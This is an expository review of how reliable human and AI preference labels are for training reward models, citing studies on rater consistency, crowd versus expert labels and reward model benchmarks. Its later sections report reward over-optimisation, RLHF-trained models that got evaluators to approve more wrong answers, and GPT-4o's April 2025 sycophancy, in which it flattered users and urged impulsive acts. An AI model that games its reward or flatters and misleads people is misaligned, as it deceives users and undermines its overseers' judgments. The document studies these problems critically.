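When Stiennon and colleagues took the most common label from three raters, agreement with the researchers rose from 72% to 77%. Independent mistakes would produce a similar rise. If everyone is equally accurate, 72% agreement implies that each person is right about 83% of the time. A majority of three would then be right 92% of the time and agree with a researcher on 78% of pairs. But a shared preference for long summaries could produce the same agreement rates.

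High agreement among AI labellers raises the same doubt. In *TaP*, AI models agreed with one another more than 90% of the time, more often than people did. The models may have been better at the task, or they may have learned the same biases from similar training data.

Throwing out the pairs that raters disagree on is risky too. *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) found that a reward model for summaries gave better results when its training data included pairs with a range of agreement levels.

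### Asking the same person again

Repeating a comparison can show how much of the disagreement between raters comes from people who waver.

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) describes a study of whether people like chatbot answers that draw on personal information about them. Participants compared answers to questions they had previously asked ChatGPT. Three days later, ten of them judged some of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices.

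| First judgment | Chose the same answer again | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Much better | 34 of 46 | 73.9% |
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 | 58.6% |
| All | 51 of 75 | 68.0% |

The retest was very small, so the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from 60% to 84% for strong preferences and from 41% to 75% for slight ones, even if we ignore that all the answers came from ten people. The gap between strong and slight preferences could easily be due to chance.

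People could also choose "about the same", and switching to that option counted as not repeating their choice. Someone choosing at random among the five options would pick the same side again only 40% of the time, so 58.6% shows some consistency. But the researchers had selected pairs of answers that differed substantially, which should have made choices easier to repeat.

People are more consistent when they feel strongly, and the researchers tested their reward model only on strong preferences. Training only on which option people chose gives strong and very slight preferences the same weight.

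People in this retest repeated their own choices about as often as raters in the other datasets agreed with one another. Much of the disagreement between raters may therefore come from individual raters changing their own answers, although the tasks were too different for a close comparison.

Repeated judgments can be much more consistent on other questions. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people rated how similar two answers were on a five-point scale, and every repeated rating was within one point of the original. This test is lenient, since two random ratings would be that close about half the time, but random ratings would not pass it every time. Different people still agreed only weakly on how similar the answers were in meaning.

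### Whether there was a preference to record

A rater who changes their mind may have had no opinion in the first place. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that people's answers to some political questions correlated only weakly with their later answers. He concluded that many had no real attitude and had answered anyway. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that the same thing happens with preference labels. They distinguish four kinds of response, with examples from PRISM, a dataset in which people scored chatbot answers out of 100. In each example, one person scored the same answer differently on different occasions.

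| Kind of response | Example | Scores | Suggested treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| No real attitude | A polite reply to "Hello" | 10, 50, 100 | Discard it or give it less weight |
| Preference made up on the spot | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model | 87, 54 | Ask a better question |
| Artefact of the question or task | A reply that only repeated the prompt | 47, 1 | Fix the task or screen the raters |
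| Genuine preference, though unsettled | A reply agreeing with a political opinion | 63, 85 | Train on it |

Ghafouri and colleagues propose four tests to tell these apart:

- **Repeat the item later.** Large changes suggest that the rater has no real attitude.
- **Reword the item without changing its meaning.** Large changes suggest a preference made up on the spot.
- **Swap the order of the answers.** A changed choice suggests that the rater is cutting corners.
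- **Ask about several items that involve the same value.** Conflicting answers suggest that the rater has no settled position.

A rater who always takes "helpful" to mean "comforting" when the company means "informative" would pass all four tests, just as a rater with a genuine preference should. To detect this misunderstanding, researchers would have to interview raters or compare how different groups use the word.

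In PRISM, Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in which the same person gave identical answers from the same model scores at least 15 points apart. They classed 25 as showing no real attitude, 14 as preferences made up on the spot, four as artefacts and one as genuine. We can't infer from these counts how common each kind is among all labels, because the researchers looked only at inconsistent ones. The classification also depended on their view of whether anyone could have a preference. They classed all 18 cases involving greetings, thanks and similar small talk as "no real attitude" because they could think of no reason to prefer one score to another, though a rater annoyed by the rest of the conversation might have had a reason.

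It's also hard to tell from the paper how common inconsistency is. The main analysis finds large differences in 136 of 683 closely matched PRISM pairs (20%), but a later check with the same similarity threshold finds them in 24,138 of 43,933 pairs (55%). The paper doesn't clearly explain the gap.

### Similar prompts and minority views

The evidence on rewording comes from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people each rated how harmful 150 prompts were, from 0 to 100. No prompt appeared twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues looked for similar ones and judged three pairs to be equivalent. In 17% of the comparisons within those pairs, a person's two ratings differed by more than 30 points.

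However, a rater may have noticed a difference between similar prompts that the researchers thought unimportant. In the most striking case, one person rated two requests about overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems 100 and 0. The group also rated the first request about 15 points higher on average, which could mean that the wording misled people or that the first request really did sound more dangerous. For a pair about finding weaknesses in software, 22% of people gave ratings more than 30 points apart, but the two averages differed by only one point because the individual differences largely cancelled out, as random errors should.

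Ghafouri and colleagues then tested the effect of removing a company's inconsistent raters. They report that this flipped the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6% of prompts and moved mean ratings by about 13 points. Their detailed results suggest smaller effects. Using only the more consistent half of the raters flipped 17 of the 150 verdicts, or 11%, and using only the less consistent half flipped 11 verdicts. The 18.6% seems to be the sum of the two, since 28 out of 150 is 18.7%. The 13 points is the gap between the two halves' average ratings, so dropping one half would move the overall average by only about 6.5 points.

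Some verdicts would flip even if a company removed a random half of its raters, especially because Li and colleagues chose mostly borderline prompts. The simulation also used panels of only five raters, and Ghafouri and colleagues did not compare their result with the effect of random removal.

The measure of inconsistency is a bigger problem. Ghafouri and colleagues counted a rater as inconsistent if their ratings of prompts on one theme, such as self-harm, varied almost as much as their ratings of a random set of prompts. But Li and colleagues had generated the prompts to range from harmless to dangerous on the same subject. A rater who sensibly gives 5 to a question about preventing self-harm and 95 to a request for methods will therefore look less consistent than one who gives both 80 because the subject is alarming.

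This may explain why the "consistent" raters gave higher harm ratings. It also makes filtering risky, because removing the other half of the raters would remove the more lenient opinions. Ghafouri and colleagues found that age, politics, education and other traits barely predicted inconsistency, so filtering might not exclude any particular demographic group. It could still exclude a minority view that some people in every group hold. They acknowledge that nobody yet knows whether such filtering produces better reward models.

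Repeating identical items avoids having to decide which prompts are equivalent. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5% to 8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 other items between an item and its repeat. In their example, repeating 5% adds $250 to a $5,000 budget. They recommend at least 15 to 20 repeats per rater, but this is too few to measure one person's consistency well. With 20 repeated choices between two answers, someone who is consistent 70% of the time could easily score anywhere from 50% to 90%, and someone clicking at random could score 70%.

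## Crowd labels compared with expert labels

A company that doubts its raters' judgment can pay more to hire people who know the subject. Few public datasets show whether experts would give different labels, because few record who gave each label. MultiPref (2024) does, for 10,461 comparisons between answers from six AI models. Two crowdworkers (people who do small online tasks for pay) and two screened experts labeled each comparison. *ResponseRank* (2025) describes the experts as people with a graduate degree in the relevant field.

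### Two crowdworkers and two experts

*Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026), a preprint by a single independent researcher, compared crowdworkers' labels with experts' labels. Raters could choose either answer or call a tie, and the two experts gave different labels on 50.1% of all comparisons. Two raters who disagree have no majority label, so Jha focused on the 2,885 comparisons where the experts agreed with each other and the crowdworkers did too. On these, the two groups gave different labels 23.6% of the time and chose opposite winners 9.2% of the time. In the other disagreements, one group chose a winner and the other called a tie.

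Jha calls 9.2% a floor because raters who agree with each other are probably judging easier comparisons. But 9.2% of 2,885 is only about 265 comparisons, or 2.5% of the whole dataset, which is the same figure Jha reports when every split pair of raters counts as a tie. Other ways of settling the splits give figures as high as 29.8%, so the result depends heavily on how a researcher treats disagreements between two experts.

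The 9.2% also doesn't show that expertise made the difference. Suppose all four raters are equally skilled, and each independently picks the better answer 80% of the time. Among comparisons where each pair is unanimous, the pairs would still choose opposite winners about 11% of the time, because sometimes both raters in one pair are wrong while both in the other are right.

Jha's other dataset, MT-Bench, raises the same doubt. The people who designed its questions and a group of recruited experts judged some of the same answers. Both groups were skilled, but in the 246 comparisons where the members of each group agreed among themselves, the two groups chose opposite winners 8.5% of the time.

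A better test would use every comparison in which two raters chose one answer and two chose the other. If expertise made no difference, an expert would be equally likely to side with the other expert or with either of the two crowdworkers, so the experts would agree in a third of these cases. A much larger share would show that the two groups judge differently. Jha doesn't report the share. There should be many such cases, since *Diverging Preferences* (2024) found conflicting preferences in about 39% of MultiPref's pairs.

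### Why the ranking stayed the same

Jha also ranked the six models by how often they won, using the experts' labels and then the crowdworkers', and got the same order both times.

Crowdworkers and experts can disagree on individual comparisons and still give models the same win rates, because the disagreements can cancel out. Suppose two models are compared 1,000 times, and experts and crowdworkers choose opposite winners in 92 of those comparisons. If the crowd favours each model in 46 of the 92, each model's win rate is the same under crowd and expert labels. If the crowd favours one model in 70 and the other in 22, the first model's win rate is 4.8 percentage points higher under crowd labels than under expert labels.

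In MultiPref, disagreements between crowd and expert labels mostly cancelled out. Switching from expert to crowd labels moved the models' win rates by between −2.1 and +2.8 points. These shifts were too small to change the rank of one model, which was 11.1 points from its nearest neighbour, but the other gaps were all under 3 points, so those models could change order. Jha estimates that the closest two models, 0.8 points apart, had a 38% chance of swapping places.

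With more models in the same range, the gaps shrink. Jha estimates that changing the raters would alter the order of ten evenly spaced models 86% of the time, and of twenty almost always. These figures are uncertain because Jha's check of the formula behind them doesn't use the real gaps between models. The formula gives a 28% chance of some change with six models, which matches the result of resampling the real comparisons, but it assumes the models are spaced 4 points apart. With the real gaps, it must give at least 38%, since the closest pair alone has that chance of swapping. The 86% is therefore only a rough indication that longer rankings change more easily.

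Jha conjectures that the cancelling won't protect reward models, because they learn from individual labels, but did not train one to test this. The effect probably depends on what the disputed labels have in common. If crowdworkers make occasional random mistakes, a reward model trained on many thousands of pairs should average out most of them. If they favour long answers, a ranking might not show the bias. Each of the six models might write the longer answer in half of its comparisons and so gain nothing overall, but the reward model could still learn to reward length. A company would struggle to notice this because, according to *ResponseRank*, training data typically has only one label per comparison.

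In an earlier comparison, from 2024, Wei-Lin Chiang and colleagues, who ran Arena, had graduate students re-judge a sample of the site's public votes. Voters agreed with these experts 72% to 83% of the time, and the experts agreed with each other 79% to 90% of the time. But every vote was between GPT-4 Turbo and a much weaker model, which made the better answer easier to spot, so the result is weak evidence about votes between two leading models today.

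### Translation

Machine translation researchers have compared crowdworkers with professionals in more detail. Freitag, Foster and colleagues (*Experts, Errors, and Context*, 2021) took news articles from a 2020 competition and collected ten translations of each. People produced three of the ten English-to-German translations and two of the ten Chinese-to-English ones, and machines produced the rest.

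Crowdworkers and six professional translators per language pair scored each translated sentence from 0 to 6. Six other professionals instead marked every error, up to five per sentence. A minor error usually counted as 1 penalty point and a major one as 5, while a sentence too garbled to analyse counted as 25. Freitag and colleagues treat these error totals as the standard.

Ten translations make 45 possible pairs. The table, calculated from the published rankings, shows how many of those pairs each group ordered the same way as the error totals. Guessing would match about 22 or 23 of them.

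| | English to German | Chinese to English |
|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers: pairs in the same order | 41 | 27 |
| Professionals: pairs in the same order | 44 | 44, with one tie |
| Crowdworkers' ranks for the human translations | 1st, 2nd, 5th | 2nd, 7th |
| Professionals' ranks for the human translations | 1st, 2nd, 3rd | 1st, 2nd |

The crowdworkers did well on German. Their main mistake was ranking a human translation that linguists had deliberately reworded as much as possible below two machine translations. Freitag and colleagues take this as a sign that crowdworkers prefer literal translations because they are easy to check. But the competition's own German raters, a mixture of researchers and translators, ranked the same translation last of the ten, so the preference isn't confined to untrained people.

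On Chinese, the crowdworkers' ranking was not much better than guessing, although they and the professionals agreed on the two worst machine systems. Some of the disagreement was probably random error, because each sentence had only one crowd rating, compared with three from professionals, and the crowd's average scores all fell between 4.83 and 5.11.

More raters would have reduced the random error, but not the crowdworkers' shared leniency. They gave the German machine translations an average score of around 5, while professionals gave between 3.3 and 4.0. *Attaining the Unattainable?* (2018) describes the same leniency in a project covering 11 languages, where crowdworkers rated machine translations higher than professionals did and corrected very little.

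The competition's official Chinese ratings had a more basic problem. The crowdworkers compared each translation only with another English translation, never with the Chinese text. They scored only one human translation and ranked it last of nine.

According to *Error Analysis Prompting Enables Human-Like Translation Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2023), error marking by professionals then became the usual standard in the yearly contest for automatic translation scores, and the 2022 contest used 15 professional annotators for three language pairs. Error marking is slow, and Freitag and colleagues estimate that a dependable ranking needs about 950 marked sentences per system for German and 3,700 for Chinese.

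Professionals who only gave scores from 0 to 6 ranked the systems almost exactly as the error totals did, so this cheaper method may be enough for some purposes, such as ranking systems. Hiring translators mattered more for the ranking than having them mark errors. The two methods agreed much less about single sentences, with a rank correlation of only about 0.5. MultiPref also found a stable ranking despite a lot of disagreement about individual items.

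### Summaries

*The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* cites studies from 2010 and 2021 which found that crowd ratings of summaries did not track expert ratings. The experts' own ratings became reliable only after they met to settle their differences.

The paper's own results are more encouraging about paid raters. It trained reward models on comparisons that researchers and paid raters made between summaries of online posts, then checked the models' scores against expert ratings of news summaries. The best model trained on a mixture of clear and disputed comparisons had a rank correlation with the experts of 0.74 on whether a summary picked out the important content, but only 0.35 on whether it matched the facts in the article. A model trained on the comparisons with the highest agreement reached 0.75 on facts.

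So the labels reflected much of what experts look for, even though older crowd ratings did not. One possible reason is that these raters chose between two summaries, which may be easier than scoring a single summary. Another is that some of the raters were researchers.

### Medical answers

Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025), in *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy*, studied how lay people rate medical answers they have little means of checking. The figures here come from the 2024 preprint, *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*.

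The researchers took 150 questions that patients had asked doctors on a health website and had GPT-3, a model from 2020, answer them too. Four physicians rated 44% of the AI answers as low in accuracy. Then 96 lay people each read ten answers, without knowing who or what had written them.

| Source of the answer | Called it valid | Trust (1–5) | Would follow it (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor | 81% | 3.85 | 3.68 |
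| AI, high accuracy | 95% | 4.26 | 4.00 |
| AI, low accuracy | 87% | 4.06 | 3.85 |

Lay readers called 87% of the low-accuracy AI answers valid and trusted them about as much as the doctors' answers. They also found both kinds of AI answer easier to understand than the doctors', which may be why they rated the AI answers so highly.

However, the physicians' verdicts are a weak standard. An answer counted as low in accuracy if three physicians said "maybe" and the fourth said it was accurate, so some of these answers may have been largely right. The physicians also knew that an AI had written these answers. When other physicians judged the same answers without knowing the source, they found no significant difference in accuracy between the AI's answers and the doctors'. The first group may have shared a bias against AI.

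A newer study found lay people much harder to fool. Denecke and Gabarron (2026), in *But it sounded confident*, showed 115 people 15 short chatbot conversations about five health problems, such as heartburn or a child's high fever. Ten of the chatbot's answers were accurate and five were not. On average, 75% of participants thought an accurate answer was accurate, and 23% thought an inaccurate answer was accurate. The figure for inaccurate answers ranged from 11% for heartburn to 36% for a headache with disturbed vision. Participants also trusted wrong advice less, by about 2 points on a 7-point scale.

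Pooling made the result better still. If we take the most common opinion about each answer, the crowd was right about all 15.

The two studies probably reached different results because they tested different kinds of errors. GPT-3's mistakes occurred in answers meant to be correct, whereas Denecke and Gabarron had an AI write inaccurate answers on purpose, which may have made the errors cruder. Their participants also saw three answers to each health problem, so a bad one could stand out by contradicting the others. The researchers decided which answers were inaccurate without asking a clinician. Their study is good evidence that lay people notice some bad advice, but not that they would notice a subtle omission.

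In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026), five physicians and ten lay people rated answers from three newer models to 30 patients' questions. The physicians gave ChatGPT-5 the highest marks for accuracy and completeness, while the lay people rated all three models about equally. The panels were tiny, and because the lay people rated only trust, clarity and usefulness, the study doesn't show whether they could have spotted the more accurate answers if asked. Among ChatGPT's answers, those the physicians found more complete and accurate tended to be harder for lay people to understand, so training on lay preferences could push a model away from such answers.

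### Emotional support

In *What Users Cannot See*, Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) tested whether lay people notice "endorsement", their term for a chatbot agreeing with a user who complains about a friend that the friend is to blame. The user may want comfort, which a chatbot can give without endorsement. They worry that endorsement could entrench a one-sided view of the quarrel.

Ninety-four lay people rated AI replies to posts from Reddit, a discussion website, using descriptions of what to look for. Two clinically trained raters examined 60 of the same replies. A majority of the lay raters caught 18 of the 30 instances of endorsement that both trained raters had marked, or 60%, with a plausible range from 42% to 75%. The majority rarely saw endorsement where the trained raters saw none. Even with the descriptions, individual lay raters hardly agreed with one another about endorsement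 (0.08 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement).

They also rated friend-style and therapist-style replies as about equally helpful, although the friend-style replies endorse more. This is weaker evidence of a blind spot, because a person can notice endorsement and welcome it. The study didn't measure whether endorsement does harm, and Chi and colleagues accept that agreeing with someone who has been treated unfairly can be the right response.

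The trained raters also disagreed among themselves, with a kappa of only 0.40 for endorsement. Adding more raters might not resolve this. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) argues that mental-health experts disagree because they hold different clinical philosophies, so an average of their ratings may represent none of them.

### Whether AI judges agree with experts or the crowd

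Because experts are expensive, many developers now ask an AI model to judge answers instead. They usually justify this by showing that the AI judge agrees with people, so it matters whether those people are crowd workers or experts.

Jha had three freely downloadable models judge 2,500 MultiPref comparisons each, and all three agreed more with the crowdworkers than with the experts, by 6.9, 5.2 and 3.7 percentage points. These figures exclude comparisons where a judge changed its verdict when the two answers swapped places, which happened between 24% and 45% of the time. With all comparisons included, the gaps fell to between 2.2 and 4.3 points, and two of them could be due to chance.

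Jha suspects that the judges agree more with the crowdworkers than with the experts because their developers trained them on crowd labels, but could not check this. Another explanation may be that the crowdworkers' labels contained less random error than the experts', which made them easier for any judge to match. Jha reports how often the experts disagreed but gives no such figure for the crowdworkers.

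In Chi and colleagues' study, by contrast, the two AI judges agreed more with the trained raters (weighted kappa of 0.63 to 0.72) than with the lay raters (0.30 to 0.42). Random error explains part of this gap too, because the lay ratings were so inconsistent. The instructions may explain more of it, since Jha's judges gave an overall preference, while Chi's worked through a list of nine behaviours that the researchers had drawn up with a clinical psychologist. AI judges may agree more with experts when experts have helped decide what they should look for.

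Detailed instructions don't always help AI judges enough. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (2026) tested several sets of scoring instructions on medical answers that clinicians had checked for missing information. The AI judges would score a complete answer higher than an incomplete one between 49% and 66% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Clinicians would still have had to review more than 90% of all the answers to catch 90% of the ones they were looking for.

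### Which tasks need experts

Lay raters are good enough when a judgment requires only the material in front of them and ordinary experience. They can tell whether a reply is polite, whether it answers the question, and which of two explanations they can follow. They can also tell a strong system from a much weaker one. Lay raters are better than experts for finding out what the public enjoys, since trained readers of fiction often prefer different prose.

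Expert raters are worth paying for when finding a fault takes knowledge that the text doesn't supply. A reader who knows no Chinese cannot see that an English sentence mistranslates a Chinese one, and a patient cannot notice that an answer omits a warning they didn't know a doctor would give. Smooth writing makes these faults harder to suspect. Such answers need expert labels even if crowd labels appear to rank models the same way, because a reward model will learn from each label.

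Hiring one expert per comparison works poorly because a second expert would often dispute the label. In MultiPref, two experts disagreed half the time. For a test set, where each label has to be trustworthy, it makes more sense to have several experts judge fewer answers and mark specific errors as the translators did. Where experts disagree on principle, as therapists may, the company has to decide which approach its model should follow.

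Lay raters might be able to do some borderline tasks under better conditions. Denecke and Gabarron's participants did well when they saw several answers to the same medical problem. A company could test this cheaply by showing raters three answers instead of two, or by giving them a reliable reference page, and then having doctors check a sample of their ratings.

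## Crowd labels checked against correct answers and later results

Expert labels are still opinions, and experts often disagree. A stricter test compares crowd labels with a result that doesn't depend on opinion, such as whether a program runs correctly. Researchers can also apply this test to the reward model trained on those labels and to the language model trained with that reward model.

### Scoring a reward model

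The cheapest way to check a reward model is to give it pairs of answers for which the researchers already know the better one, and count how often it scores that answer higher. Guessing would get 50%. Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, wanted to know which version of this test best predicts how a language model will turn out after training. They used two criteria:

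- **Public votes.** They took 16,038 choices that 6,120 Arena visitors had made between answers from 20 well-known models.
- **Correct answers.** They took 2,555 prompts on maths, science, programming, general knowledge and following instructions. A language model answered each one 32 times, and a computer checked every answer, for example by running the program.

The second test takes all 32 answers from the same model, which makes it harder because right and wrong answers are written in much the same style.

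The best reward model picked the voter's choice in 67% of pairs, excluding ties. This is better than it sounds, because voters often disagree with one another. If Arena's voters agreed as often as Stiennon and colleagues' raters did, even a perfect predictor of the majority view would match a single voter only about 83% of the time.

On the questions with correct answers, the same reward model picked the right answer from a pair 69% of the time on average, ranging from 59% for difficult science questions to 79% for maths. A rule that favours longer answers was right 46% of the time overall and only 31% of the time on programs, so a crowd that preferred longer programs would do worse than chance.

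### Nine reward models and a public vote

These scores matter only if they predict what happens after training, so Frick and colleagues ran the whole process:

1. They had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, write 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts.
2. Nine reward models each scored all the answers. For every prompt, the top answer became the preferred one, and an answer from a random place in the ranking became the rejected one.
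3. They trained nine copies of Llama, one on each reward model's choices, with a method that learns directly from pairs.
4. They put the copies on Arena for six days in September 2024, along with three unmodified models, and collected 12,190 votes.

The most popular copy scored 1,216 and the original Llama scored 1,178, so voters comparing the two would choose the copy about 55% of the time. Four of the nine copies scored slightly below the original, although the margins of error overlap. Training on a reward model's choices therefore doesn't reliably please voters.

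The best predictor of a copy's popularity was how often its reward model had matched individual votes. How well the reward model ranked the 20 models in the vote data barely predicted the copy's popularity. This supports Jha's conjecture that errors that cancel out in a ranking can still do harm in training.

Accuracy on questions with correct answers predicted popularity less well, and maths was the most useful subject. Scores on RewardBench, the standard test at the time, correlated negatively with popularity among these nine reward models. A reward model's result in its weakest categories predicted popularity better than its average result did. Frick and colleagues suggest that a language model can exploit any kind of prompt on which the reward model is unreliable.

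The paper reports an overall correlation of 0.77 between its tests and the final vote, but with only nine reward models, the underlying correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.95. The researchers also compared a dozen measures across many categories, so the best one probably looks better than it is. Several of them had built the reward model behind the winning copy, though the voters didn't know which copy was which.

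The bigger limitation, as with Arena's AutoEval, is that the final scores also came from human preferences, so the test could not reveal biases that the voters shared. When Frick and colleagues adjusted those scores for style, accuracy on votes predicted them slightly less well than before, while accuracy on correct answers predicted them as well as before. Some of the advantage of accuracy on votes may therefore have come from the two sets of voters liking similar styles.

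### RewardBench 2

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) mostly used tests with correct answers for the final check too. This new version of RewardBench has 1,865 prompts, most of them from previously unpublished real conversations. In most categories, the reward model has to pick the one good answer out of four, so guessing gets 25%.

Leading reward models scored about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on the original RewardBench. The best, a version of Liu and colleagues' Skywork-Reward-V2, scored 84% overall but 66% on precise instructions such as "answer without the letter u".

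One category covers a problem caused by forced choices. If a prompt asks for a colour of the rainbow, "red" and "green" are equally good, but the rater has to pick one, and the reward model may learn a meaningless preference. A good reward model should score every colour of the rainbow above every wrong answer and give the colours nearly equal scores.

Malik and colleagues then checked whether reward models that score higher on their test, RewardBench 2, also pick better answers on other tests. They had a language model write 16 answers to each question from seven other tests, and had each of 113 reward models pick one answer per question. RewardBench 2 scores had a correlation of 0.87 with the quality of the answers picked.

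The scores were much less useful for predicting the results of RLHF. Malik and colleagues trained one language model with 17 different reward models and measured its average score on nine tests. Reward models with low scores on RewardBench 2 tended to produce worse results, but those that scored between about 50 and 68 all raised the language model's average from 54.1 to around 60. Some with high scores produced much worse results because they came from a different model family than the language model being trained, or had learned from different kinds of prompts.

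A reward model can therefore be good at recognising better answers in general and still train a particular model poorly. Malik and colleagues also cite a 2025 finding by Noam Razin and others that training depends on the spread of a reward model's scores as well as on its accuracy. If one reward model scores two answers 5.1 and 5.0, and another scores them 8 and 2, both rank the answers the same way, but the first provides a much weaker training signal.

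### When disagreement does little harm

Labels can be useful even if they aren't very accurate. In *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?*, Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024) trained programs to stand, walk and run in a computer simulation, some with a crowd's preference labels and others with computer-generated labels.

The trained programs could perform similarly even when the two sets of labels did not agree closely. The crowd's labels gave better results early in training, and the computer's labels did so at the end. Training only on examples where people agreed strongly did not meaningfully improve the results.

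Random errors would explain this, since most of them average out over many labels, but a shared mistake, such as taking a bouncy stride for a fast one, would not average out. Metcalf and colleagues' tasks are also far simpler than writing, and anyone can see whether a simulated figure has fallen over.

### How selection magnifies a shared bias

Suppose each answer has some quality, Q, and some surface appeal, A, such as a confident tone. The two are unrelated, and raters reward them equally, so an answer's reward is R = Q + A. A model writes 32 answers and the developer keeps the one with the highest reward. If Q and A follow bell curves, that answer's reward will be about 2.07 standard deviations above average, and its expected gain in quality is

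gain in quality = 2.07 × cov(Q, R) / sd(R)

Here cov(Q, R) is the covariance, which is positive if better answers tend to get higher rewards, and sd(R) is the standard deviation of the reward. If Q and A both have a standard deviation of 1, the covariance is 1 and sd(R) is √2, so quality and appeal each rise by about 1.5. Choosing on quality alone would raise quality by 2.07.

If appeal varies twice as widely as quality, sd(R) becomes √5, and quality rises by only 0.9 while appeal rises by 3.7. Raters still weight quality and appeal equally, point for point, but answers differ more in appeal, so appeal determines the outcome of more comparisons.

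The table adds cases where quality and appeal conflict. All gains are in standard deviations of quality.

| Standard deviation of appeal | Correlation of quality and appeal | Gain in quality | Gain in appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.9 | 3.7 |
| 2 | −0.5 | 0 | 3.6 |
| 2 | −0.7 | −0.6 | 3.6 |

Quality falls when its covariance with the reward is negative. If appeal varies twice as widely as quality, this happens when the correlation between appeal and quality is below −0.5. The two could conflict in this way in medicine, where the ChatGPT answers that physicians in Afolabi's study found more complete tended to be harder for lay people to understand.

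In this example, choosing from more answers pushes quality further in the same direction. With real reward models, quality can also rise at first and then fall, which researchers call over-optimisation. Suppose 2% of a model's programs are wrong but contain something that earns them the top score. The candidates will include at least one of these 8% of the time with 4 programs and 48% of the time with 32. If the reward model otherwise picks a correct program 60% of the time from 4 and 70% from 32, its overall success rate falls from 55% to 37%.

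Frick and colleagues observed over-optimisation on programming questions, where many reward models picked worse programs once they had more to choose from. According to their paper, picking the best of 32 answers changes a model's output about as much as common RLHF methods do, so over-optimisation can also happen during RLHF training. To limit it, developers usually penalise a model for moving too far from how it wrote before that training.

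### Approval and correctness before and after RLHF

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured how well people could judge a model's answers before and after the model was trained with RLHF. The study used two small models, each with about 7 billion parameters. One answered questions about long passages by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice, and the other wrote programs.

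Thirty-five freelancers, many of them teachers, writers or editors, judged the answers to the questions. They had three minutes for each answer and could see the passage. Ten students with Python experience judged the programs. They had ten minutes for each program and could run the code. Both groups earned more for correct judgments. Wen and colleagues checked the freelancers' verdicts against an answer key and the students' verdicts against a full set of program tests.

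The question-answering model was trained with two reward models, one based on people's judgments of similar answers and one based on Arena votes. There were too few human judgments of programs to train a reward model, so programs were rewarded for passing the two easiest tests. That reward correlated with the students' verdicts (0.59) almost as well as the students' verdicts did with one another (0.63).

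| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Share of wrong answers approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgments of similar answers | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, Arena votes | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two easy tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Evaluators approved more answers after training in all three cases, but the answers were hardly more correct. In the first case, evaluators were wrong more than half the time after training.

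Evaluators used the full three minutes on the questions both before and after training, and spent slightly longer on programs after it, so laziness does not explain the rise in errors. The error rate rose for between 71% and 90% of evaluators, depending on the case, which means the result did not come from a few gullible people. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness itself, the models became more accurate, and people approved the models' wrong answers far less often.

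However, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'* casts doubt on the question-answering results. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll tried to reproduce part of the experiment and found that the code cut off the passages after a few hundred words. In about 87% of cases, the remaining text did not contain enough information to answer the question. The reward models received no passage at all, so they had little basis for judging an argument except how plausible it sounded.

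Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with the Arena-based reward. They gave both models the full passages, switched to a newer language model and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed around 50%.

The full passages seem to account for most of that improvement, because accuracy stayed close to chance when the researchers made the other changes but kept the shortened passages. When they reran the original setup, accuracy fell as the reward rose. It did not fall with the other changes in place, so the choice of model or the added reasoning also made some difference.

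Another version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, includes Wen and colleagues' defense of their setup. They argue that many companies can't afford to train on long texts, and they say they withheld the passages from the reward model because real raters often lack time to check a long source.

Their defence is partly convincing, because raters often judge answers they can't check, as the lay readers of medical advice did. But a company that wanted correct answers would probably not train a model on questions the model couldn't answer. The results for questions show what can happen when neither the model nor the reward has access to the facts, and they probably exaggerate the effect of ordinary RLHF.

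The problem affects the results for programs too, though less severely. Chandna and colleagues found that the code cut off about a third of the programming problems, but they did not rerun that experiment. They also did not repeat any of the tests with human evaluators, so nobody knows how well people would have judged their corrected model's answers.

### GPT-4o in April 2025

Chandna and colleagues accept that training on feedback can reward a model for misleading people, and say this has already happened in products trained on users' ratings. OpenAI has described one case in which user ratings probably helped make a product worse.

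On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Researchers call this behaviour sycophancy.

The update added a new reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons that users can click after an answer. It also changed how the model used fresh data and its memory of earlier conversations. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. The company believes that together they weakened the main reward, which had kept sycophancy in check. It also believes that user ratings probably made the problem worse, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

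OpenAI had several warnings and reassurances before the release:

- Its automatic tests generally looked good, but none of those it used to approve releases measured sycophancy.
- A small group of users tried the new model, and their ratings and behaviour suggested that they liked it.
- Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. Some were worried about its tone and style, but none of them explicitly reported sycophancy.

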